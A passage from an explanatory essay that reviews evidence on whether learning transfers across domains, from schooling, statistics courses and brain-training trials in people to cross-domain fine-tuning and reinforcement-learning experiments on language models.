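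Chase and Simon tested only three players, so they could easily have missed a small difference on the random boards. Fernand Gobet and Simon (1996) later reviewed experiments with random positions and found that strong players generally kept some advantage, though a much smaller one than on real positions. This is weak evidence that strong players have better general memory, because a random board contains a few familiar groupings by accident, and someone who knows tens of thousands of groupings will recognise more of them than a beginner. The advantage therefore shrinks as familiar patterns become rarer, even though the board, the pieces and the task stay the same.

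### What a year of school adds

The evidence for a broad effect is much better for a year of school, which covers many subjects, than for narrow training such as Latin or chess. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How much does education improve intelligence?*, combined 142 estimates from 42 datasets covering more than 600,000 people. All the estimates came from quasi-experiments, in which researchers don't assign people at random but have some other way to separate the effect of training from selection. The results are in IQ points, on a scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15.

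| Comparison | IQ points per extra year | Corrected for publication bias |
|---|---|---|
| People with similar earlier test scores but different amounts of later education | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| People affected and unaffected by a change in the law on compulsory schooling | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Children on either side of the birthday cutoff for starting school | 5.2 | 4.2 |

Publication bias is the tendency of journals to publish striking results and of researchers not to submit disappointing ones. Correcting for it lowered all three estimates, but none fell to zero.

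The birthday comparison works because two children born a few days apart can be a whole grade apart. Researchers estimate how much scores rise with age within a grade, extend that trend across the cutoff, and attribute any remaining jump to the extra year of school. In a study of more than 12,000 Israeli children, a year of school had about twice the effect of a year of age. This design gives the least useful estimate of far transfer because nearly half of its tests covered reading, arithmetic and other things that schools teach directly. The gain was 6.2 points on those tests and 3.8 on the others. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob also found no study that checked whether these gains lasted into adulthood.

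Comparing people with similar earlier scores covers most of a lifetime, but the early test measures ability imperfectly, and a teenager who goes on to university may differ from one with the same score who leaves school. Some of the estimated 1.2 points therefore probably reflects selection. The estimated benefit was also smaller in older people, falling from about 2.2 points at age 18 to 0.5 at 83.

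Changes in the law provide the most convincing evidence. In the 1960s Norway added two years of compulsory schooling, at different times in different municipalities. Young men took an intelligence test when they entered military service, so researchers could compare those schooled under the old and new rules. They estimated that each extra year of schooling raised scores by 3.7 points. Across all the studies of such laws, the estimate was 1.7 points at age 18 and 2.4 at 71, but the two figures did not differ reliably. The main limitation is that these laws affect only pupils who would otherwise have left early, and an extra year may do less for pupils who would have stayed anyway.

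Two IQ points are about 0.14 standard deviations, a modest gain from a year of schooling. Several years might produce a substantial gain, but Ritchie and Tucker-Drob knew of no rigorous study of whether the gains accumulate or level off.

Psychologists also disagree about what the IQ gains from schooling consist of. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, a tendency psychologists summarise as a general factor called *g* (unrelated to the effect size *g*). If schooling raised general ability, scores should rise on all tests, and most on those most closely tied to the general factor. But schooling could also raise an IQ score by teaching separate skills, such as vocabulary or working quickly through written questions.

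Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found gains on tests of reasoning, memory and speed as well as knowledge, but they could not choose between the two accounts because almost all the studies they combined had looked at separate tests rather than the general factor. In 2015, Ritchie and two other colleagues had examined the question more directly in 1,091 Scots who took tests at 11 and again at about 70. In the model that fitted best, education was linked to particular skills and not to general ability. This is evidence for the narrower account, but the participants came from one generation in one country, and no law or lottery had varied their schooling.

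School is the closest human counterpart to training on many dissimilar tasks, so the estimates are better evidence about broad training than about a model trained heavily on mathematics. As with pretraining, far transfer may account for little of the gain.

### Statistics and everyday reasoning

*The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning* (Darrin Lehman, Richard Lempert and Richard Nisbett, 1988) gives better evidence that one kind of training transfers. It tested graduate students in psychology, medicine, law and chemistry at the start of their training and two years later. Some questions called for statistical reasoning about everyday events. A typical one asks why athletes who have a brilliant first season usually do less well in their second. A statistical answer is that a brilliant season usually involves some luck, which is unlikely to recur, though many people suggest pressure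 or complacency instead.

Over the two years, psychology students improved on the statistical questions by about 70 percent and medical students by about 25 percent, while law and chemistry students hardly changed. Law students did improve on problems involving if-then rules, as did psychology and medical students. Selection is not a good explanation, since the researchers followed the same students over time and the four groups had started at similar levels. A general effect of maturity or graduate study would have shown up among the chemistry students.

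The students improved at the kinds of reasoning their courses used. Psychologists and doctors constantly deal with uncertain causes and with people who differ from one another, while chemists can usually control their materials. A statistical rule is useful in many more areas than a memory trick for digits, because it applies to sport, medicine and hiring.

Students taking a reasoning test know that they should reason carefully, so this was not quite spontaneous transfer. Geoffrey Fong, David Krantz and Nisbett had avoided that problem in 1986 by telephoning men on an introductory statistics course at home and asking for their opinions on sport, without mentioning the course. Men called near the end of term gave more statistical answers to some of the questions than men called near the start. This is a stronger example of unprompted transfer than any of the puzzle experiments, perhaps because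 the students had practised the rules for a whole term on many different examples.

### Arithmetic in markets and classrooms

Transfer can also fail within what looks like a single subject. Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025), in *Children's arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics*, studied children who sell goods in Indian markets, most of whom also went to school. Researchers posing as customers bought odd quantities, such as 800 grams of potatoes at 20 rupees a kilogram and 1.4 kilograms of onions at 15. They asked for the total (37 rupees) and paid with a 200-rupee note. In Kolkata, at least 95 percent of the 201 children got each transaction right by the second try, mostly in their heads. Only 32 percent could divide a three-digit number by a single digit on a standard school test.

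The researchers then compared 400 working children in Delhi with 200 schoolchildren of similar age who had no experience of selling. The last row of the table comes from a later survey in the same city.

| Task | Working children | Schoolchildren |
|---|---|---|
| Written division, presented as in school | 15% | 56% |
| Real sales, or a pretend market for the schoolchildren | 96–99% | 51–69% |
| Made-up sales as problems, paper allowed and no time limit | 76% | 96% |
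| Word problem about shopping, no paper, first try | 36% | 1% |

The word problem was about a boy who takes 200 rupees to market and buys two vegetables. It should have been familiar to both groups, since schoolchildren see such problems in class and working children do the same calculation every day. The working children rounded numbers and broke them into parts, turning 11 × 43 into 10 × 43 plus 43. Many schoolchildren turned multiplication into long written additions, and some used tally marks. These methods were too slow for a market and of little use without paper.

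Since the children were not randomly assigned to groups, the researchers looked for other explanations. Paying the working children for correct answers made no detectable difference, and encouraging them reduced their stress without raising their scores. The working children had about one grade less schooling on average, which could explain their poor division but not their better result on the word problem. Among the working children, those still at school did almost twice as well on abstract problems as those who had left, but no better on the word problem.

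The paper's title is still somewhat too strong. With paper to write on and no time limit, the schoolchildren solved 96 percent of the made-up sales, so they could apply school arithmetic to shopping under classroom conditions. The working children's skills also carried over to some extent. They solved 96 percent of made-up sales involving their own goods at their usual price, 88 percent at a new price, 69 percent with a second item and 61 percent when the items also came in unfamiliar units. Some of that decline was due to longer calculations, not unfamiliarity. When the researchers read out additions and multiplications with no context, the working children still got 64 percent right, compared with 72 percent when the same numbers were given in a concrete setting.

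A vague hint enabled most of Gick and Holyoak's students to solve the ray puzzle. But surprisingly, working children did not score better when Banerjee and colleagues prompted them to put an abstract problem into a familiar setting. Noticing the connection was apparently not the main obstacle. Banerjee and colleagues think the children switched to school methods they had never mastered, which fits the finding that they used pen and paper more often as problems became less like their work. The working children and the schoolchildren had learned different procedures that are both called arithmetic. A language model could similarly do well on contest mathematics and badly on the sums in a company's accounts, although both would count as mathematics in a forecast.

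### Caplan's case that learning is narrow

The economist Bryan Caplan uses results like these in *The Case Against Education* (2018) to argue that employers reward degrees mainly as signals of intelligence and diligence, and only slightly for what students learned. The claim that school teaches people how to think would undermine this argument, and Caplan rejects it. In a 2012 Econlib post, he summed up a century of transfer research as showing that "learning is highly specific".

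Caplan also drew on a survey of American adults, in which many high-school graduates could not work out how much they would save on 140 gallons of oil if they saved five cents a gallon. If skills transferred reliably, he argued, people this weak in general skills would be almost unemployable, yet most do their jobs competently because they specialise and practise. The survey is good evidence that people can learn a job without strong general skills, but it does not show whether school improves those skills, because the same adults might have done even worse with less schooling.

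Caplan is mostly right about individual subjects. Thorndike's research and the Nuremberg study give little reason to study Latin to improve reasoning or mathematics. But *The Case Against Latin*, a post on Caplan's blog Bet On It, goes too far in saying that Latin does not improve performance in the native language, since the Nuremberg pupils got better at German grammar. The statistics students are a more serious exception, because they used what they had learned on problems far from their coursework. The Perkins and Salomon review that Caplan quoted in 2012 also ends more hopefully than his post, as one of his readers pointed out. It concludes that education can produce plenty of transfer if teachers design it to do so.

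The schooling estimates are the hardest evidence for him to explain. When a law keeps pupils in school for another year, they score about two IQ points higher, and the gain is still there at around age 70. Most of the tests in those studies did not cover material that schools teach directly, so the gain is hard to reconcile with the view that pupils learn only the content of their lessons.

Caplan could reply, with some justification, that two points is a small gain for a year's work and that a higher test score doesn't necessarily mean a better mind. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob knew of no study showing that IQ points gained from education themselves improve people's work or health. If the Scottish result is typical, school teaches many specific skills, so pupils gain more than Caplan claims, though he is largely right that each gain is narrow.

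## Randomised trials of chess, music and brain training

Researchers can rarely assign children at random to years of Latin, but they can assign them to a few months of chess or a few weeks of memory practice. Random assignment removes selection bias, because the groups differ at the start only by chance. Attention and expectation can still affect the results, so the best trials also have an active control group.

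### Working-memory training

Working memory holds the information a person is using at the moment, such as the running total in a sum. People with more working-memory capacity tend to do better on tests of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. This suggested that training working memory might also raise fluid intelligence. In *Improving fluid intelligence with training on working memory* (2008), Susanne Jaeggi and colleagues reported that it did, and companies were soon selling the exercise from the study.

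In the dual n-back exercise, a trainee watches a square jump around a screen while listening to a series of letters. When *n* is 2, the trainee presses one key if the square is where it was two steps earlier and another if the letter matches the one from two steps earlier. In the series K, T, K, the third letter is a match. The program raises *n* after a good round and lowers it after a bad one, so the task stays difficult.

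Jaeggi's volunteers trained on the n-back for about 25 minutes a day over 8, 12, 17 or 19 days. They improved more than untrained people on fluid intelligence tests made up of visual patterns with a missing piece, and those who trained for more days gained more. According to *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity*, the training explained about 7 percent of the variance in the final intelligence scores. This looked like far transfer, since the tests have little in common with the n-back.

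Redick, Shipstead and colleagues (2013) pointed out in *No evidence of intelligence improvement after working memory training* that the evidence was weaker than the headline result suggested. The result combined four small studies, some with only seven or eight people in a group. One study used a different intelligence test from the other three, and the time limit for the test was 10 minutes in some studies and 20 in another. The two shortest courses of training produced no reliable gain, so the apparent effect of longer training could also be described as two studies that found transfer and two that did not. The people who trained were compared with people who had done nothing between the tests.

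Redick and colleagues ran a trial designed to avoid these problems. One group trained on the dual n-back for 20 sessions, an active control group trained on a visual search task for the same number, and a third group did no training. In the visual search task, people looked for a letter F among Es and Ts, and the display became more crowded as they improved. The 73 people in the final analysis took 17 other tests before, halfway through and after the training, including eight of fluid intelligence and three of multitasking. Both trained groups got much better at their own task, but neither showed positive transfer to any of the other tests.

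Thompson, Waskom and colleagues got much the same result with 58 young adults in *Failure of Working Memory Training to Enhance Cognition or Intelligence* (2013). Their active control group practised tracking several moving objects at once. Both groups trained for about 40 minutes a day, five days a week, for four weeks. The table gives average scores before and after training.

| Test | n-back group | Object-tracking group | No training |
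|---|---|---|---|
| n-back accuracy | 1.09 → 2.60 | 1.14 → 1.38 | 1.15 → 1.41 |
| Object-tracking speed | 6.28 → 7.19 | 6.76 → 14.3 | 6.13 → 6.36 |
| Remembering items while doing sums | 47.4 → 58.5 | 47.0 → 51.7 | 51.6 → 60.1 |
| Fluid intelligence (Raven's matrices, out of 17) | 13.3 → 13.2 | 13.6 → 13.3 | 13.3 → 12.7 |

The improvements on the trained tasks were still there six months later, so the training had worked. But the n-back group gained 11 points on another working-memory test, while the people who did no training gained 8.5, a difference well within the range of chance. Fluid intelligence did not improve in any group.

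Before training, participants' n-back and Raven's scores correlated at 0.50. Anyone relying on that correlation would have expected the large n-back improvement to come with higher Raven's scores. A correlation between two abilities across people is therefore weak evidence that training one will improve the other.

Neither trial was large enough to rule out a small benefit, but later work supports the same conclusion. *Dual N-Back Working Memory Training in Healthy Adults* (Lawlor-Savage and Goghari, 2016) compared the n-back with processing-speed training in 57 adults aged 30 to 60 and found no transfer. Anna Soveri and colleagues pooled n-back studies in 2017 and found large gains on other versions of the n-back but only small gains on everything else. Scores on other working-memory tests improved no more than scores on fluid intelligence tests, according to *Working memory workout*, the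 Psychonomic Society's summary of the results. If training had enlarged working memory, scores on those working-memory tests should have improved more. The trainees had probably learned ways of doing one kind of task, as S. F. had with his race times.

### Television viewers and schoolchildren

These trials had only a few dozen people each. In 2010 Adrian Owen and colleagues published one with 11,430 people, recruited through a BBC science programme. The volunteers, aged 18 to 60, trained online for six weeks and were supposed to do at least ten minutes three times a week. One group practised six tasks involving reasoning and planning. Another practised six tasks like those in commercial brain-training games, covering memory, attention, mathematics and visual skills. The active control group looked up answers to obscure questions on the internet.

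Both training groups improved at the tasks they practised. On reasoning and memory tests they had not practised, they did no better than the control group, who had looked up trivia. The group that had trained its memory could recall about 0.03 more digits than before, while the control group gained 0.2. Owen's team calculated that the memory-trained group would need almost four years of training at that rate to remember one extra digit.

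The size of the trial makes a meaningful benefit from this amount of training very unlikely. But people trained little, averaging about 24 sessions, or roughly four hours if each lasted ten minutes. Most of the more than 50,000 people who registered did not finish, and those who did may have been unusually keen. Robert Howard, one of Owen's co-authors, said in a statement from King's College London that the findings did not make training young children or elderly patients pointless. The team asked volunteers aged 60 and over to carry on training, and in 2015 it reported small benefits in their reasoning and in how well they said they coped with everyday tasks.

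The largest trial of chess lessons took place in English primary schools. John Jerrim and colleagues randomly assigned 100 schools either to give their nine- and ten-year-olds up to 30 hours of chess lessons over a year or to carry on as usual. They then compared nearly 4,000 pupils' results in national examinations taken a year after the lessons ended. The effect on mathematics was 0.01 standard deviations, and science and reading did not improve either.

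The Chess in Schools trial found no benefit even though it used a passive control group, which normally makes training look better. Defenders of chess lessons object that earlier studies tested children straight after the lessons, and that a benefit could have faded within a year. This is possible, but a gain that disappears in a year would be of little use to a school. Defenders also point out that about half of all the pupils scored above 75 percent on the mathematics exam, so it may have been too easy to show much improvement in the stronger ones. But children eligible for free school meals, who score lower on average and have more room to improve, also showed no benefit.

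### Better controls, smaller effects

Before the English trial, the evidence for chess had looked quite good. *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) brings together three meta-analyses of children's training. The chess studies showed an overall gain of 0.34 standard deviations in school and mental ability tests, and 0.38 in mathematics alone, but the gains were much smaller in studies with better controls.

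| Training | All studies | Passive controls | Active controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.34 | Nearly all the studies | 0.10 (one study) |
| Music | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Working memory, far transfer | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Working memory, other memory tasks | – | 0.46 | 0.44 |

The last row shows that the near-transfer gain hardly changed with active controls. This makes it less likely that the control activities were useful enough to hide the benefit of training, because the near-transfer gain would then have shrunk too. The far-transfer gains in music and working memory mostly disappeared, which suggests that much of the benefit in the weaker studies came from attention, novelty or expectation.

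A 2016 study provides some direct evidence that expectation can raise test scores. Cyrus Foroughi and colleagues recruited students with two flyers, one advertising a study of brain training and cognitive enhancement and the other simply a study. All the students then did the same hour of n-back practice. The next day, those who had answered the brain-training flyer scored the equivalent of 5 to 10 IQ points higher on intelligence tests than they had before the practice, while the others had not improved. The same hour of practice can hardly have made only one group more intelligent. However, the students chose which flyer to answer, so the groups may have differed in more than their expectations.

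Jocelyn Parong, Jaeggi and two colleagues avoided that problem in 2022 by randomly assigning people to receive positive or negative information about the training. People with positive expectations gained more, whether they trained their working memory or did a control task. But the working-memory group also gained more than the control group regardless of expectations, which is some evidence that the training itself helped. Another team had reported in 2021 that changing people's expectations did not affect their scores. Expectation therefore seems able to produce gains in some trials, but the usual size of the effect is uncertain. An active control group controls for it only if its members expect to benefit as much as the trained group does.

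### Combining the meta-analyses

*Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, 2019) is a second-order meta-analysis, meaning it combines the results of other meta-analyses. It covers working-memory training in four populations, three kinds of video-game training, music, chess, and exercise games for older people, with a separate average for each. The data came from 332 samples with almost 22,000 participants. The method also tests whether these averages differ by more than chance would produce.

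They corrected the averages for publication bias as well. A small study usually reaches statistical significance only if its estimate is large, so the small studies that journals publish tend to exaggerate the effect. One of their corrections fits a line through the studies:

$$g_i = b_0 + b_1 \times SE_i$$

Here *g* is the effect in study *i* and *SE* is its standard error, which is larger in smaller studies. The value *b*₀ is the effect the line predicts for a study with no sampling error. For example, if studies with a standard error of 0.3 have an average effect of 0.25 and those with a standard error of 0.1 have an average effect of 0.09, the corrected effect is 0.01.

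| Studies included | Near transfer, working-memory training | Far transfer, working-memory training | Far transfer, all programmes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| All, corrected for publication bias | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Active controls only | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Active controls only, corrected for publication bias | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

Only near transfer remained after both corrections. It was about twice as large in typically developing children (0.35) as in adults (0.17). Average far transfer did not differ between programmes by more than chance. Sala and colleagues conclude that the lack of generalisation is "an invariant of human cognition".

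The zero in the last row depends partly on their choices. They assumed that the true effect of training could not be negative. When the first test for publication bias found no clear evidence of a benefit, they generally used whichever estimate was closest to zero. This rule pulls the average towards zero and makes the programmes look more alike. But the far-transfer estimates in the row above, which doesn't use the rule, are already only 0.03 and 0.04. The case against far transfer therefore depends much more on the active control groups than on the correction for publication bias.

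### Disputes over the averages

The case for an exception is strongest for music. A larger meta-analysis by Sala and Gobet (2020), covering 54 studies and almost 7,000 children, found an average benefit of 0.18, which fell to 0.06 with active controls. Bigand and Tillmann (2021), in *Near and far transfer*, reanalysed the same data and argued that some of the comparisons were unfair. In several studies, the control group practised the sounds of speech and then took a test on them, so those children needed only near transfer to do well, while the music group needed far transfer.

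Bigand and Tillmann removed 21 such results out of 254, then a few outliers and the studies that had not tested the children beforehand. The average benefit rose to 0.23, and the difference between active and passive controls was no longer statistically significant. They also found that in the 21 removed results, the music groups did not do reliably worse than the groups that had trained more directly for the test.

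Bigand and Tillmann's objection to those control groups is good, but it does not establish a benefit of 0.23. That figure combines studies with active and passive controls, and the difference between the two may be real even though it falls short of significance. The 110 results with active controls averaged 0.056, and the 21 that Bigand and Tillmann removed averaged −0.126. If every result counts equally, the remaining 89 average about 0.10. This rough calculation suggests that music has at most a small benefit when the control groups are both active and fair.

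Another objection is that an average over chess, video games and memory drills has no clear meaning, much as Barnett and Ceci argued about far transfer in general. The usual reply is that results would differ by more than chance if some programmes worked and others didn't, and the observed results don't differ that much. This reply is reasonable for working-memory training, which has dozens of studies, but much weaker for chess, because only three of the nine chess studies in the second-order meta-analysis had active controls.

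The most serious objection is that the training was too short. Twenty 40-minute sessions come to about 13 hours, and few people would expect that to change their general abilities. Sala and Gobet (2019) reply in *Cognitive Training Does Not Enhance General Cognition* that even years of school raise general ability only slightly, so a few hours of training are unlikely to raise it. They also cite a study in which musically trained twins had the same IQ as their untrained co-twins. The twin study is better evidence about long training, because musicians practise for years and twins share a home and many or all of their genes.

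However, the comparison with school partly supports the objection. Suppose an extra year of school, with about 950 hours of lessons, raises IQ by two points. If the gain builds up evenly, 13 hours would add about 0.03 points. A trial would need several million people in each group to detect that. Short trials can refute the claim that a few weeks of practice make people noticeably more intelligent, which Jaeggi's results suggested and some companies advertised, but they cannot rule out a broad effect from thousands of hours of training.

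### Twenty years of follow-up in older adults

The best-known evidence for lasting benefits comes from ACTIVE, an American trial that enrolled 2,832 people aged 65 and over in the late 1990s. It randomly assigned them to training in memory, reasoning or speed of processing, or to a control group with no training. Each course had ten sessions of about an hour over five or six weeks. In the speed training, people identified an object in the middle of a screen while locating another near the edge, and the program showed the objects more briefly as the trainees improved. Some trainees also had up to eight booster sessions over the next three years.

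Each course improved the ability it trained and not the other two. After five years, the benefits were 0.76 standard deviations for speed, 0.26 for reasoning and 0.23 for memory. After ten years, the benefits were still 0.66 for speed and 0.23 for reasoning, but the memory benefit had gone. It is impressive that ten hours of practice had such lasting effects, but they are not far transfer. Expectation is a poor explanation for them, because all three groups had trained and could expect to improve, yet each improved only on its own kind of test.

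The evidence for benefits in daily life is mixed. After ten years, about 60 percent of trained people and 50 percent of controls reported managing tasks such as shopping and finances at least as well as at the start. But the trained groups did no better overall than controls when tested on practical tasks, such as reading medicine labels. People who remember being trained may rate their own abilities more generously.

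In February 2026 Norma Coe and colleagues reported a more surprising result from 20 years of medical insurance records. Among people who did speed training and attended at least one booster session, 105 of 264 (40 percent) were diagnosed with dementia, compared with 239 of 491 (49 percent) in the control group. After adjusting for length of follow-up, their risk was about 25 percent lower (95 percent confidence interval 5 to 41 percent). Speed training without boosters had no detectable effect, and neither did memory or reasoning training.

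If the effect is real, it is remarkable far transfer from less than 20 hours of practice on a computer. Patients' hopes for the training are also unlikely to have had much effect on diagnoses in insurance records decades later. But only people who had attended most of the first ten sessions could have boosters, and reliable attenders may have been healthier to begin with. This would also have favoured the memory and reasoning groups that had boosters, which showed no clear benefit, so selection alone does not explain the result well. Chance is a more serious concern, because the trial made six comparisons (three kinds of training, each with and without boosters), and this one would not be statistically significant after a strict correction for that number. The result is worth testing in another large trial, but it is not yet secure evidence of far transfer.

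### Learning to program

Estimates for programming lessons are much larger. Ronny Scherer, Fazilat Siddiq and Bárbara Sánchez Viveros combined 105 studies in 2019 and found an average benefit of 0.49 standard deviations. The benefit was 0.75 for other programming tasks (near transfer) and 0.47 for skills outside programming (far transfer). The far-transfer benefit was largest for creative thinking and mathematics, smaller for reasoning and spatial skills, and absent for literacy.

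Programming is a more plausible source of transfer than the n-back. A pupil who writes a program to draw a hexagon has to work out its angles, break the job into steps and find mistakes, all of which help in mathematics. By the theory of identical elements, programming should therefore bring some benefit in mathematics, and this would not be especially far transfer. The lack of benefit for literacy also fits the theory.

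However, many of the studies compared pupils learning to program with pupils who had no alternative activity, and many did not assign pupils at random. Going from passive to active controls reduced the estimates by 0.22 for music and 0.13 for working-memory training. A similar reduction would still leave programming with a far-transfer benefit of 0.25 or more, larger than any benefit that remains in the other fields. But the reduction for programming could be larger, since chess also had a respectable estimate of 0.34 before a large trial by Jerrim's team undercut it.

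A large trial of programming in England gave a similarly disappointing result for mathematics. ScratchMaths was a two-year course that used programming to teach mathematical ideas to children aged nine to eleven. Its evaluators randomly assigned more than 100 schools to teach it or not. After one year, pupils who took the course were 0.15 standard deviations ahead on a test of computational thinking, which includes skills such as following and correcting a set of instructions. At the end of the course, the effect on national mathematics examinations was zero. Some schools taught only part of the material, and teaching all of it might have produced a better result. Still, the trial is a strong reason to doubt that ordinary programming lessons raise mathematics scores by anything close to half a standard deviation.

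### What a null average excludes

There is strong evidence that these programmes don't typically produce a benefit large enough to be useful. Sala and colleagues also pooled all 134 samples with active controls, without correcting for publication bias, and found an average far-transfer effect of 0.03 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.00 to 0.07. This rules out an average gain of even a tenth of a standard deviation, at least on the tests the researchers used.

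A few programmes could still work. If one in ten produced a gain of 0.3 standard deviations and the rest did nothing, the average gain would be 0.03, which matches the observed average. Most of the studies were too small to identify the programmes that work. The typical group had about 20 people, but reliably detecting an effect of 0.3 takes about 175 people per group. At that size, a study of a programme that works will usually find no significant effect, and some studies of useless programmes will look successful by chance.

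Bransford and Schwartz's objection applies to these trials too, since researchers generally tested people after training and did not measure whether it helped them learn new tasks faster. Redick's trainees did no better at a simulated air-traffic task, but nobody knows whether they would have needed less practice to become good at it.

Nearly all of this training was also narrow. Even the commercial-style course in Owen's trial had only six tasks, all short computer exercises. The results are strong evidence against the idea that practising one demanding activity for a few weeks makes people better at most other activities. No trial of this kind has tested training that covers hundreds of dissimilar tasks, so these results are of little use in predicting its effects.

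## Training a language model in one domain and testing it in another

Researchers can run transfer experiments on language models that would be impossible with people. They copy one base model several times, train each copy on a different domain, and test every copy on every domain. The results fill a grid, with training domains as rows and test domains as columns. The diagonal shows ordinary learning, and every other cell shows transfer. Because the copies start out identical, selection cannot explain later differences between them. Each copy also serves as an active control for the others.

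### Mathematics by imitation and by trial and error

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, an open Alibaba model with 14 billion weights, on about 47,000 mathematics problems. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), one copy learned to imitate a larger Qwen model's solutions that reached the right answer. In reinforcement learning (RL), another copy wrote its own solutions and was rewarded when the final answer was correct. The table gives average scores on three groups of four tests.

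| Tests | Before | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7% | 49.8% | 53.8% |
| Other reasoning: science, coding, planning, medical questions | 30.2% | 45.3% | 51.0% |
| Tests needing little reasoning, such as following instructions | 45.7% | 21.1% | 53.2% |

(The paper prints 60.0 for RL on other reasoning, but the four scores it lists average 51.0.)

Both methods roughly doubled the mathematics score, but SFT also cut the score on the less demanding tests by more than half. Machine-learning researchers call this forgetting. It is a form of negative transfer in which new training damages an existing ability.

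RL probably did less damage because it changed the model less. RL can only reward text that the model already produces some of the time, while SFT trains the model to imitate another model's writing. Huan and colleagues compared each copy's word choices with the base model's. When asked to write a resignation email, the RL copy differed from the base model's first choice of word in 14 places. The SFT copy differed in 158, often using words like "Wait" and "Hmm" that belong in a long mathematical solution.

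The size of the positive transfer is less certain. Huan and colleagues measure it with an index:

$$\text{transferability index} = \frac{\text{average relative gain on other tests}}{\text{average relative gain in mathematics}} \times 100$$

A relative gain is the change divided by the starting score, so a rise from 10 to 20 percent counts as much as one from 40 to 80. The RL copy's index for other reasoning was 79.6, but nearly 90 percent of the gain behind that figure comes from one planning test, ACPBench, where the score rose from 10.7 to 65.4 percent. Without ACPBench, the index would be about 15. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) later gave the same test to the same base model, which scored 54.3 percent before similar training and 66.1 percent after. The two teams' scores differ by less than one point for the trained model but by more than 40 for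 the untrained one, so most of the apparent gain on ACPBench probably came from how Huan's team prompted or graded the base model.

Low starting scores often cause this problem. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), a base model solved only 13 percent of a standard set of mathematics problems, largely because its answers were not in the format the grader required. It solved 55 percent after supervised fine-tuning on a different mathematical task, and 65 percent after subsequent reinforcement learning. Some of the first gain came from learning the answer format.

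### Grids of six domains

A team led by a different Cheng (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) built a collection of problems called Guru for *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*. It covers mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, tables and simulation (working out what a short program does without running it). The team used RL to train copies of two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 32 billion weights, each on 3,000 problems from a single domain.

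Performance in mathematics, code and science improved even when the copy had trained on a different domain. Performance in logic, simulation and tables improved little unless the copy had trained on that domain. The pattern was much the same in both model sizes. Even in mathematics and code, the gains from training on other domains were mostly on the easier tests and were much smaller on hard contest problems.

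The Guru team suggests that pretraining explains the difference. Base models are pretrained on a great deal of mathematics, code and science, so almost any RL may elicit abilities they already have. Their pretraining includes far fewer logic-grid puzzles, so they have to learn that skill from examples. Other groups' models, trained from the same Qwen2.5 bases with a focus on mathematics, scored only about 1 percent on these puzzles. The 7-billion-weight Guru model, which was trained on them, scored 39 percent. The explanation is plausible, but the team did not measure how much of each domain the pretraining data contained.

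Training on harder problems also transferred less well in some cases. When the Guru team trained the 7-billion-weight model mainly on difficult mathematics problems, it scored 21.7 percent on a competition test, up from 15.8 percent with the full range of difficulty. But its score on HumanEval, a test of fairly simple programming, was 9.2 points lower. Mixing the domains worked better. A copy trained on all 18,000 problems did about as well in each domain as a copy trained only on that domain, and sometimes better. Both copies were trained on the same number of problems from that domain, so the other 15,000 did no obvious harm.

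A smaller experiment included subjects closer to office work. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (*Breaking Barriers*, 2025) used RL to train three copies of a 1.5-billion-weight model, one on mathematics, one on code and one on general knowledge, with 40,000 problems each. Training on mathematics improved code scores more consistently than training on code improved mathematics scores. Both lowered scores on a group of tests covering law, finance and medicine. Overall, the mathematics copy gained 3.1 points in its own domain and lost 1.8 elsewhere. The knowledge copy improved at mathematics but got worse at the knowledge tests, perhaps because questions in law and medicine have so little in common.

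When Hu and colleagues repeated the mathematics training on a small Llama model from Meta, its scores outside mathematics rose by 1.4 points instead of falling. The average effect on other domains was therefore close to zero, and whether scores rose or fell depended on the base model.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferability for General Reasoning*, found that mathematics was one of the poorest sources of transfer. They trained small models on 1,000 problems from each of six domains similar to Guru's. Training on tables raised simulation scores by 14.6 points, while training on mathematics raised them by only 5.0. They suggest that because the models saw so much mathematics and code in pretraining, more practice in either only sharpens an existing skill. If they and the Guru team are both right, heavy pretraining on a domain makes it easy to improve by training on other domains,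 but also makes it a poor source of improvement for them.

The 14.6-point gain conflicts with the Guru finding that simulation gains little from training in other domains. One possible reason is that Yang and colleagues' Qwen model began at about 15 percent on two of the three simulation tests, so it may have had a lot to learn about answer formats. The Guru team tried to limit this problem by training each copy until its scores levelled off and checking the results on a larger model.

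An experiment with chat prompts gives another reason to doubt that the content of mathematics training matters much. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), researchers ran RL on ordinary chat requests, with answers graded by a reward model, a separate model that scores their quality. The trained models did nearly as well on mathematics and code as models trained on mathematics with checked answers, so most of that improvement did not require practice at mathematics. But improvement on open-ended tasks required the reward model and was larger when the practice requests were more open-ended, while training with checked answers reached a plateau. This is evidence against a forecast in which mathematics training alone teaches a model to draft contracts.

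### The same problems, opposite results

Cheng, Huang and colleagues tested directly whether the base model matters. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT by RL on the same 48,000 mathematics problems from Huan's team. Training ran for 200 steps, each with 512 problems and 16 attempts per problem. The table shows some of the results.

| Test | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 14.3 → 33.1 | 25.9 → 28.4 |
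| Programming contests (CodeContests) | 21.0 → 23.6 | 24.4 → 21.0 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| Common sense about time (MC-TACO) | 50.0 → 63.5 | 76.5 → 68.1 |
| Calling software tools (ToolUse) | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |
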